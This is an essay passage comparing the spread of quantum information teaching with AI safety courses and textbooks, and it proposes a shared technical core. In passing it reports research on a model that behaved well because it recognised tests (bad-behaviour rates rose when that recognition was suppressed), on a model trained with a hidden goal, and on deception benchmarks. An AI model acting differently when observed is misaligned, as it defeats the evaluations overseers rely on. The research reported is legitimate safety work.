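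The slides also include data on people who first used the diagrams in *Physical Review* articles between 1949 and 1954. Of these, 37% were graduate students, 45% were postdocs, and nearly all the rest were less than seven years past their doctorates. These first-time users were theorists in contact with one another. The first textbooks on the diagrams appeared in 1955, so a difficult new method can spread for years without a textbook.

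Quantum information at first spread much as Feynman's diagrams had. News of Shor's algorithm travelled by telephone and at meetings, and people from different disciplines taught each other in Turin. Preskill's notes came about three years after the algorithm and the textbook about six years after it, roughly as long as textbooks took to cover Feynman's diagrams.

Written notes also helped Feynman diagrams spread. In *Drawing Theories Apart*, a Physics Today review of Kaiser's book, a Harvard-trained physicist recalls learning the diagrams in North Carolina. He and his colleagues taught one another, and he used lecture notes by Freeman Dyson, who had done much to explain Feynman's method. Groups could study quantum information together in much the same way, using Preskill's notes.

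The main difference is that Preskill's notes were on the web. A reader needed an internet connection and enough English, but did not need to know anyone who had a copy. This let the notes reach people outside the existing network, such as a lecturer in Taiwan who built a course text on them. Newcomers to quantum information also came from several disciplines, whereas Feynman's diagrams spread mostly among young theorists who shared a training in physics. Few of these newcomers would have had a colleague nearby who could teach them what they lacked.

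Nobody seems to have made a similar count of first-time authors in quantum information, recording their career stage, original discipline and earlier contacts. Such a count could test the causal claim much better than totals of papers can. If the notes and the book made the field accessible to outsiders, the share of new authors with no adviser or co-author already in it should have risen after 1997. If that share stayed the same, personal contact was probably still the main way people entered the field.

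### Cheaper entry and a common language

The materials almost certainly made the field easier to enter. A beginner in 2001 had a broad textbook, free notes and lectures from Toronto instead of the eight short readings available in early 1996. This almost certainly saved some people time, though no one has measured how much. There is also no good evidence on how many people entered the field because of the materials.

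There is better evidence that the book affected the field's language. Rainer Blatt, an experimental physicist at Innsbruck, credited it in 2010 with introducing a common language that a growing community by then used widely, although most of that language was already in circulation. Researchers did keep going back to the book. Of the 42,530 articles that Seskir and Aydinoglu analysed, 6,929 cited it, or about one in six. The next most cited work, the original paper on teleportation, had 4,486 citations.

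This doesn't mean that the book made research better. Seskir and Aydinoglu also looked at 808 highly cited articles, and 113 of them (14%) cited the book, slightly below the share in the larger set. Even a much higher share would be hard to interpret, since good researchers might cite the standard reference more carefully.

If Nielsen had turned down Chuang's invitation in the bookstore, someone else would probably have written a broad introduction within a few years, because so many people wanted one. In the meantime, newcomers would still have had Preskill's notes and Jozef Gruska's 1999 book, and Kitaev's lectures were also being turned into a textbook. But students would have found it harder to learn the physics and the computer science from the same source, and researchers would have had no single book to send them to.

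## What AI safety courses and textbooks can take from the quantum case

AI safety is research on preventing serious harm from AI systems, including work on making them do what people intend. In 2021 a handful of people in Cambridge, England, wanted to work on it but, like newcomers to quantum information in early 1996, did not know where to start, because there were no courses and the important ideas were scattered across the internet. They began holding reading groups, which grew into the training organization BlueDot Impact.

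Newcomers to AI safety in late 2026 can choose among several free courses and textbooks, but none has the standing that Nielsen and Chuang's book has among quantum researchers. A common curriculum might help. But quantum information was well suited to teaching because its main results stayed true, it had few prerequisites, students could check their answers to exercises, and researchers largely agreed on what counted as a good result. AI safety has some of these advantages, mostly in its technical methods.

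### What newcomers can use in late 2026

AI safety has no equivalent of quant-ph. Researchers post papers to arXiv, but they also publish important work on company blogs and discussion sites. On 1 December 2025, for example, Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues posted *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* on the discussion sites LessWrong and the Alignment Forum to announce a change in Google DeepMind's research. A newcomer has to follow several sites, much as readers of quantum computing papers had to check several archive sections in 1994.

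*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) helps by sorting the work into research agendas. Its entry on *Reverse engineering*, the attempt to work out how a neural network functions by studying its parts, lists researchers, results and published critiques. It estimates that the agenda has the equivalent of 100 to 200 people working full time.

Four programmes form a rough path into research. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* is a free online course in which groups of about eight discuss readings with an expert. ML4Good (2026) runs short residential camps, with separate tracks for technical work and governance. At ARENA, a bootcamp in London, participants write code in pairs. MATS is a research fellowship that matches people with mentors. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* gives the size of the fellowship.

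| Programme | Length | What applicants need | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot's technical course | 30 hours, over six days or six weeks | A basic idea of how companies train language models, the systems behind chatbots | More than 10,000 people across all BlueDot courses since 2022 |
| ML4Good | Nine days | A first step, such as a BlueDot course | About 20 people per camp |
| ARENA | Four to five weeks, full time | Programming skill, which ARENA tests | 571 applicants and 26 finishers in May–June 2026 |
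| MATS | 12 weeks, full time | Success in several selection stages, some with a test of research judgement | About 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026 |

BlueDot Impact says it taught 400 people in 2022, 900 in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024. The page for its general introductory course, *AGI Strategy*, now gives a total of 12,000. These figures include people who studied governance or biosecurity. BlueDot Impact also says that 25% of graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, but this is hard to interpret without knowing which roles count and how many of those graduates would have found one anyway.

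ARENA publishes more detail. Participants in the summer of 2026 rated their own confidence out of 10 before and after the course. The average rose from 6.6 to 9.2 for building a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, and from 2.9 to 7.6 for one standard method of training by trial and reward. Confidence is a weaker measure than a test, however. Six of the 26 participants had full-time jobs in AI safety lined up, but all six had received their offers before the course began. Two others were in hiring processes that came about because they attended.

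Two free textbooks cover the field broadly. One of them, Dan Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, opens with four sources of catastrophe: malicious use, races between developers, failures inside organizations, and AI systems that escape human control. It then explains how AI works. Participants in the course based on the book spend the last four weeks on projects. The 2025 winners listed in *Featured Projects* include a project on attacks against groups of AI agents and another on who will control computing power in China in 2030.

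The other textbook, *AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024), is published by the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA). According to a funding request on Manifund, it adapts an accredited seminar at the École Normale Supérieure. It also comes with videos, courses and materials for teachers, so someone starting a local reading group would probably find it the more convenient of the two.

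### Two syllabuses compared

BlueDot's technical course and ARENA cover many of the same subjects but teach different skills:

| Topic | BlueDot | ARENA, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network basics | Students should know the outline already | An optional week of programming |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Not a listed topic | Most of a week |
| Training models on people's ratings of their answers (RLHF) | Reading and discussion | Participants write the code |
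| Interpretability (what happens inside models) | Reading and discussion | A week spent reproducing research results |
| Evaluations (tests of what models can and will do) | Reading and discussion | A week spent building tests |
| AI control (using a model safely even if it may be working against its users) | Reading and discussion | New exercises |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | Reading and discussion | Participants asked for it |
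| Scalable oversight (supervising work that is too hard for people to judge directly) | Reading and discussion | Participants asked for it |

As with university courses in quantum information, AI safety courses that share topics can teach students to do very different things. ARENA teaches four of the six techniques BlueDot lists. Its graduates should be able to program training on people's ratings, while a BlueDot graduate should be able to explain why such training can go wrong. The BlueDot course is better for someone deciding whether to enter the field, and ARENA is better for someone who has decided to run experiments.

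Other courses differ even on what the problem is, so students who have each taken a course on AI safety could have learned little in common. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), an eight-week reading group run by students, separates outer alignment, which concerns whether the goal that developers specify is the one they want, from inner alignment, which concerns whether the trained model pursues that goal. Stamos's *AI Safety Part I* (2026), a lecture in a Stanford course on online abuse, covers misuse, how companies build safeguards into models, and regulation.

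### How AI safety compares on the four conditions

Technical methods are the easiest part of AI safety to teach the way physicists taught quantum information. It is harder to teach theory (attempts to define and prove things about how AI systems learn and behave) and governance (the rules and institutions that control AI) this way.

| Condition | Technical methods | Theory | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
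| Results stay true | The basics do, but techniques change within months | Proofs do, but their relevance is often unsettled | History and general principles do, but rules change |
| Few prerequisites | Yes | No | No agreed list |
| Checkable exercises | Often | For proofs | For facts about rules |
| Agreement on good results | Limited | Limited, except on whether a proof is correct | Limited |

### Results that stay true

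ARENA warns that the best current techniques can become obsolete "within a matter of months". One example is superposition, which it taught in June 2026. Interpretability researchers hoped to find out what each neuron, or simple unit, in a neural network does, but some neurons seemed to do several unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. Researchers tried to separate these concepts with sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks that rewrite the neurons' activity as a longer list of features, with only a few active at a time.

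Nanda, Smith and their colleagues at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. They mostly measured how accurately the features reproduced the model's original activity, and later decided that this told them little about whether the method was useful. For example, they had predicted that a detector built from these features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. They still think the method is good for discovering things nobody was looking for, but they have made the research a lower priority.

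Cammarata later disputed this explanation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the company Goodfire. Cammarata argues that researchers misread the standard evidence for superposition, which had convinced Cammarata too. Researchers had found almost no easily interpretable neurons in the last layer of an early image network. After ordinary improvements to the network's design, with the same size and training data, Cammarata found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

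Two studies of language models soon supported this view. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that single neurons had roles they could describe briefly and predict. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But Cammarata calls the idea a working hypothesis, and testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that nobody knows whether the results apply to companies' models whose designs are secret.

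A teacher in December 2026 should therefore present superposition in neural networks as an open question, as Nielsen and Chuang did with the capacity conjecture that later proved false. Most of ARENA's basic material is less likely to become outdated, because people who learned to build a transformer can use that skill whichever side is right about neurons.

Methods can also lose their place in a curriculum even if no one has shown them to be wrong. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more tasks without writing down their reasoning, so people may catch fewer problems by reading it. A course unit on monitoring written reasoning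 would need revision for the same reason.

Even when a proof is correct, people may disagree about whether it describes real AI systems. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, set out to explain how training favours some circuits, or working parts of a network, over others. The attempt ran into a more basic problem, because nobody had said clearly enough what a circuit is. Quantum information students rarely have this problem, because they learn an exact definition of a qubit in the first lecture.

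Details of governance go out of date especially quickly. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in February 2026 the company set a goal of developing an internal method for breaking its own safeguards that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it rewards for trying. Anthropic announced in October that it had succeeded, and removed the goal from its current plan. A course that taught the February version would have been out of date by October, although how to check a company's promises would still be worth teaching.

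### A short list of prerequisites

Newcomers can start learning technical methods without a background in AI. BlueDot says that its two-hour introduction gives enough background for its technical course. ARENA asks for more, including good Python programming, but not a degree in AI. Its summer 2026 group included people from epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics. On average, they rated their skill with PyTorch, the main software for building neural networks, at 4.3 out of 10 when they arrived and 7.0 at the end of the full course. The optional first week teaches the basics, much as the introductory chapters of Nielsen and Chuang's book do.

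Theory has no comparable list, because researchers have not settled which mathematics will matter. CarolusRenniusVitellius draws on evolution, neuroscience and dynamical systems, and another theorist might need none of these. In governance, a newcomer may need some law, some politics and enough technical knowledge to understand what a rule would require. A common course could teach the technical part, but the law and politics a newcomer needs depend on the country and the job.

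### Exercises with checkable answers

Many of ARENA's exercises have a clear test of success. For example, an agent trained to play a game either learns to play it or doesn't. But participants found the exercises on evaluations, which play a large part in AI safety, less polished and slower to give feedback, and some wanted to know what distinguishes a strong evaluation from a weak one. Participants also thought the evaluations week was the easiest to study alone, so ARENA's teaching added least to the material with the hardest answers to check.

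Teachers can make some of these exercises checkable by planting an answer for students to find. In an experiment by Marks and colleagues, which the Google DeepMind team praises, one group of researchers trained a model to have a secret goal and others tried to discover it. Because the first group knew the goal, it could tell who had succeeded. This seems a good classroom exercise, since students would practise a realistic investigation and then find out whether they were right.

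Public tests of AI models are another source. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, note that these tests already measure many failures, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. A student could change a model's training and see whether its score improved. But Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* warns that these evaluations are only proxies for bad behaviour in the real world.

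A good score can also be misleading. In Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of bad behaviour by its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had fallen to 0%, but the model had become better at recognizing tests and was behaving well because it recognized them. When Lindsey's team partly suppressed this recognition by changing the model's internal activity, the rate rose to about 8%. Students who had only learned to improve the score would have missed the problem.

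Another drawback of exercises with clear scores, which quantum students did not face in 2000, is that AI systems can do many of them. Chen and colleagues had AI agents devise training methods, and the best methods significantly reduced all ten failures they studied. A curriculum made up only of such exercises would prepare people for the work that AI is likely to take over first. Courses should also give students practice in choosing problems and judging evidence, although these skills are much harder to grade.

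In theoretical work, students can check proofs, increasingly with computers, but they can't use an answer key to check whether they chose useful definitions. In governance, a teacher can mark a question about what a law requires, but whether the law is a good one is open to argument. Research advice is similarly hard to mark, and UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, lists it among the tasks "without uniquely verifiable solutions" for which it wants better tests.

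### Agreement on what counts as a good result

The most direct evidence on agreement between researchers comes from Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*. They asked ten AI safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, to score 135 research proposals written by an AI model, three for each of 45 questions. Four researchers independently scored each set of three, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then checked how often researchers in different pairs preferred the same proposal.

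Before the discussions, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion did not improve agreement overall, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only for judgements in which a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion, and these made up less than a fifth of the comparisons. The final test used 92 pairs of proposals to which a confident researcher had given clearly different scores. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers match those preferences 77% of the time, compared with 60% for the best AI model. The 77% figure comes from relatively clear cases, so it overstates agreement on a typical pair.

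A common curriculum would most directly help when one researcher doesn't know about relevant earlier work, but that caused only 9% of the disagreements in the recorded discussions. Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work on new problems, caused 23%. More experiments might settle some of these, but a textbook couldn't. Different views of how much importance, feasibility and novelty should count caused 21%. Misreadings, confusing text and doubt about whether a proposal answered the question caused 28%, and other reasons caused the rest.

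The study in Anthropic's *TASTE* was small, and its ten researchers may not represent the field. They had about six minutes for each proposal before the discussions, which one reader objected was too little time to form a considered opinion. Experts in quantum information might have done no better on a test like this, since the STOC committee rejected even Simon's finished paper on period finding.

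Even so, other evidence supports the same conclusion for technical methods. Researchers can agree on a list of open problems and disagree about which ones deserve years of effort. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists what researchers should work on, and its contributors came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and many other organizations. Nanda and Lindsey were both among them, and within two years each had announced that their team was moving away from the aim of full understanding. Nanda and the Google DeepMind team want interpretability work judged by whether it helps with useful tasks, and acknowledge that applying this standard to full reverse engineering is controversial. Cammarata's results give supporters of full understanding a reason to continue.

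Baig and colleagues tested only experimental proposals, so their figures are not direct evidence about theory or governance. In governance, there is also broad agreement on topics, but much less on policies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets out research priorities for risk assessment and trustworthy design and sorts them by policy area. When a draft AI bill leaked from Anthropic, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) judged it "not clearly superior to passing nothing" in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, because it would have overridden so much state law. Two well-informed students could both understand the bill and still disagree about whether it was better than passing nothing.

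### The case for a common curriculum

Markov Grey and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie make the strongest claim that a textbook helps people enter the field faster. In Manifund's *AI Safety Atlas*, their team argues that every hour it spends on the textbook saves hundreds of hours for everyone else. They were asking for money, but the claim is believable for a text with thousands of readers, if even a small share of them would otherwise have spent an extra hour looking for the same explanations.

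ARENA's participants also estimated that learning its four weeks of taught material on their own would have taken 9.6 weeks. If they were right, the course saved its 26 finishers nearly three years of study in total. One participant said the main benefit was having the structure and motivation to do the work at all, rather than the speed. The estimated time to learn the interpretability week's material alone fell from 3.5 weeks two courses earlier to 2.4. The latest group was more academic than usual, which may explain part of the fall, but better tools for studying alone could have contributed too.

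These estimates support good teaching, but not necessarily a shared course, since five different courses might each save their students as much time. Sharing a course has the additional benefit of saving other organizers the work of writing their own. *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* describes a 14-week part-time course that used ARENA's material with permission. The organizers covered foundations, interpretability and evaluations, left out reinforcement learning, and added three weeks of projects. People who could not move to London for a month could study much of the same material.

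Common terms would help as well. An employer can't tell from the name "AI safety course" whether a graduate has built an evaluation, read about inner alignment or studied online abuse. Agreeing on a few dozen definitions would take little effort, and researchers in quantum information standardized much of their notation without adopting a single course.

### The case against

Hardly anyone seems to have argued directly in print against a common AI safety curriculum. The best evidence against one comes from researchers discussing other topics.

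Early agreement can lead many people to work on the wrong question. The Google DeepMind team concluded that sparse autoencoders had not been useful enough to justify the field's level of investment, and Cammarata thinks that one mistaken interpretation of the evidence convinced much of the field. Courses could make such mistakes worse, because they influence what people choose to do next. In *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course*, a software engineer writes that the unit on interpretability changed what they worked on. One student may be right to make such a change, but it would be risky for thousands to make it after the same reading, because the reading could be wrong.

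Defenders of a common curriculum could reply that the people who found the standard account's faults knew it well. Cammarata had believed in superposition, and Nanda's team had worked on sparse autoencoders for a year or more. A shared account gives critics something definite to test. This is a good argument for teaching the standard account, but it doesn't justify teaching only that account.

A more practical worry is that AI safety training depends on a few people and funders. Callum McDougall founded ARENA, wrote its new chapter on alignment science, lectured there in 2026 and co-wrote the Google DeepMind post. Nanda, who also co-wrote the post, endorses BlueDot on its course page. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has supported both ARENA and the AI Safety Atlas. BlueDot calls its courses "the main entry point into the AI safety field". If these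 people shared a blind spot, most newcomers could pick it up.

Quantum information also depended on a small group and a few government agencies, and having experts write its textbooks did not make them worse. But those experts mainly explained theorems that anyone could check. Where AI safety teachers have to rely on judgement, it matters more who chooses the readings. The overlap between teachers and researchers in AI safety has not made everyone agree, though. ARENA still taught sparse autoencoders six months after its founder signed a post explaining why his team was giving them less priority.

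Rapid obsolescence is a much stronger argument against a fixed textbook than against a course that teachers keep revising. ARENA's three courses in 2026 include one held in January and February and one advertised for October and November, so it can correct its material every few months. One participant in the summer asked whether ARENA should spend less time on interpretability because companies' priorities were shifting, half a year before Lindsey described such a shift at Anthropic. But frequent revision takes money and staff time, and local groups that copied an earlier version may not notice that the material has changed, as happened with old copies of Preskill's notes.

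### A common core with competing accounts

AI safety courses could share a technical core without sharing a whole curriculum. The core could include the basics of neural networks and transformers, reinforcement learning, training on people's ratings, the design of evaluations, and enough statistics to tell a real effect from noise. A reasonable rule would be to include a topic only if people who disagree about the main dangers of AI would all find it useful. ARENA already teaches most of this, and other organizers have reused its exercises.

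Superposition would fail this test for now and belong in a second part of the course, where students compare competing accounts. They could read Cammarata beside the Google DeepMind post and write down which experiment would change their minds. On AI safety more broadly, they could compare Hendrycks's four sources of catastrophe, the MIT group's outer and inner alignment, and Stamos's emphasis on misuse. Each reading in this part should have a date and a named person responsible for reviewing it. Governance would also fit here, with separate units for different countries.

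Students could also practise judgement by repeating the exercise that Baig and colleagues designed. They would score a few proposals alone, explain their scores to someone who disagreed, and record whether each disagreement came from a misreading, a dispute about facts or a difference in values. The teacher would not need an answer key. Because the professionals agreed so little, students would also learn not to treat one mentor's opinion as the view of the whole field.

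Even a common core has drawbacks. It gives influence to the organizers who choose it and takes time from other topics. BlueDot's course lasts 30 hours, less than one week at ARENA, so a short course could only include the core's ideas and not its programming. The education researchers who surveyed quantum courses warned against losing the variety that comes from mixed disciplines, and a core designed for machine learning engineers could easily put off a lawyer or a philosopher. Limiting the core to a few weeks and letting people in governance take a shorter version would reduce that risk.

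Organizers should also measure whether their courses work. Nobody did this for the quantum schools and textbooks, so their effect on that field's growth is still unclear. ARENA turns away about 19 of every 20 applicants, and it tests and interviews many of them first. It could compare what applicants who were narrowly accepted and narrowly rejected are working on two years later.
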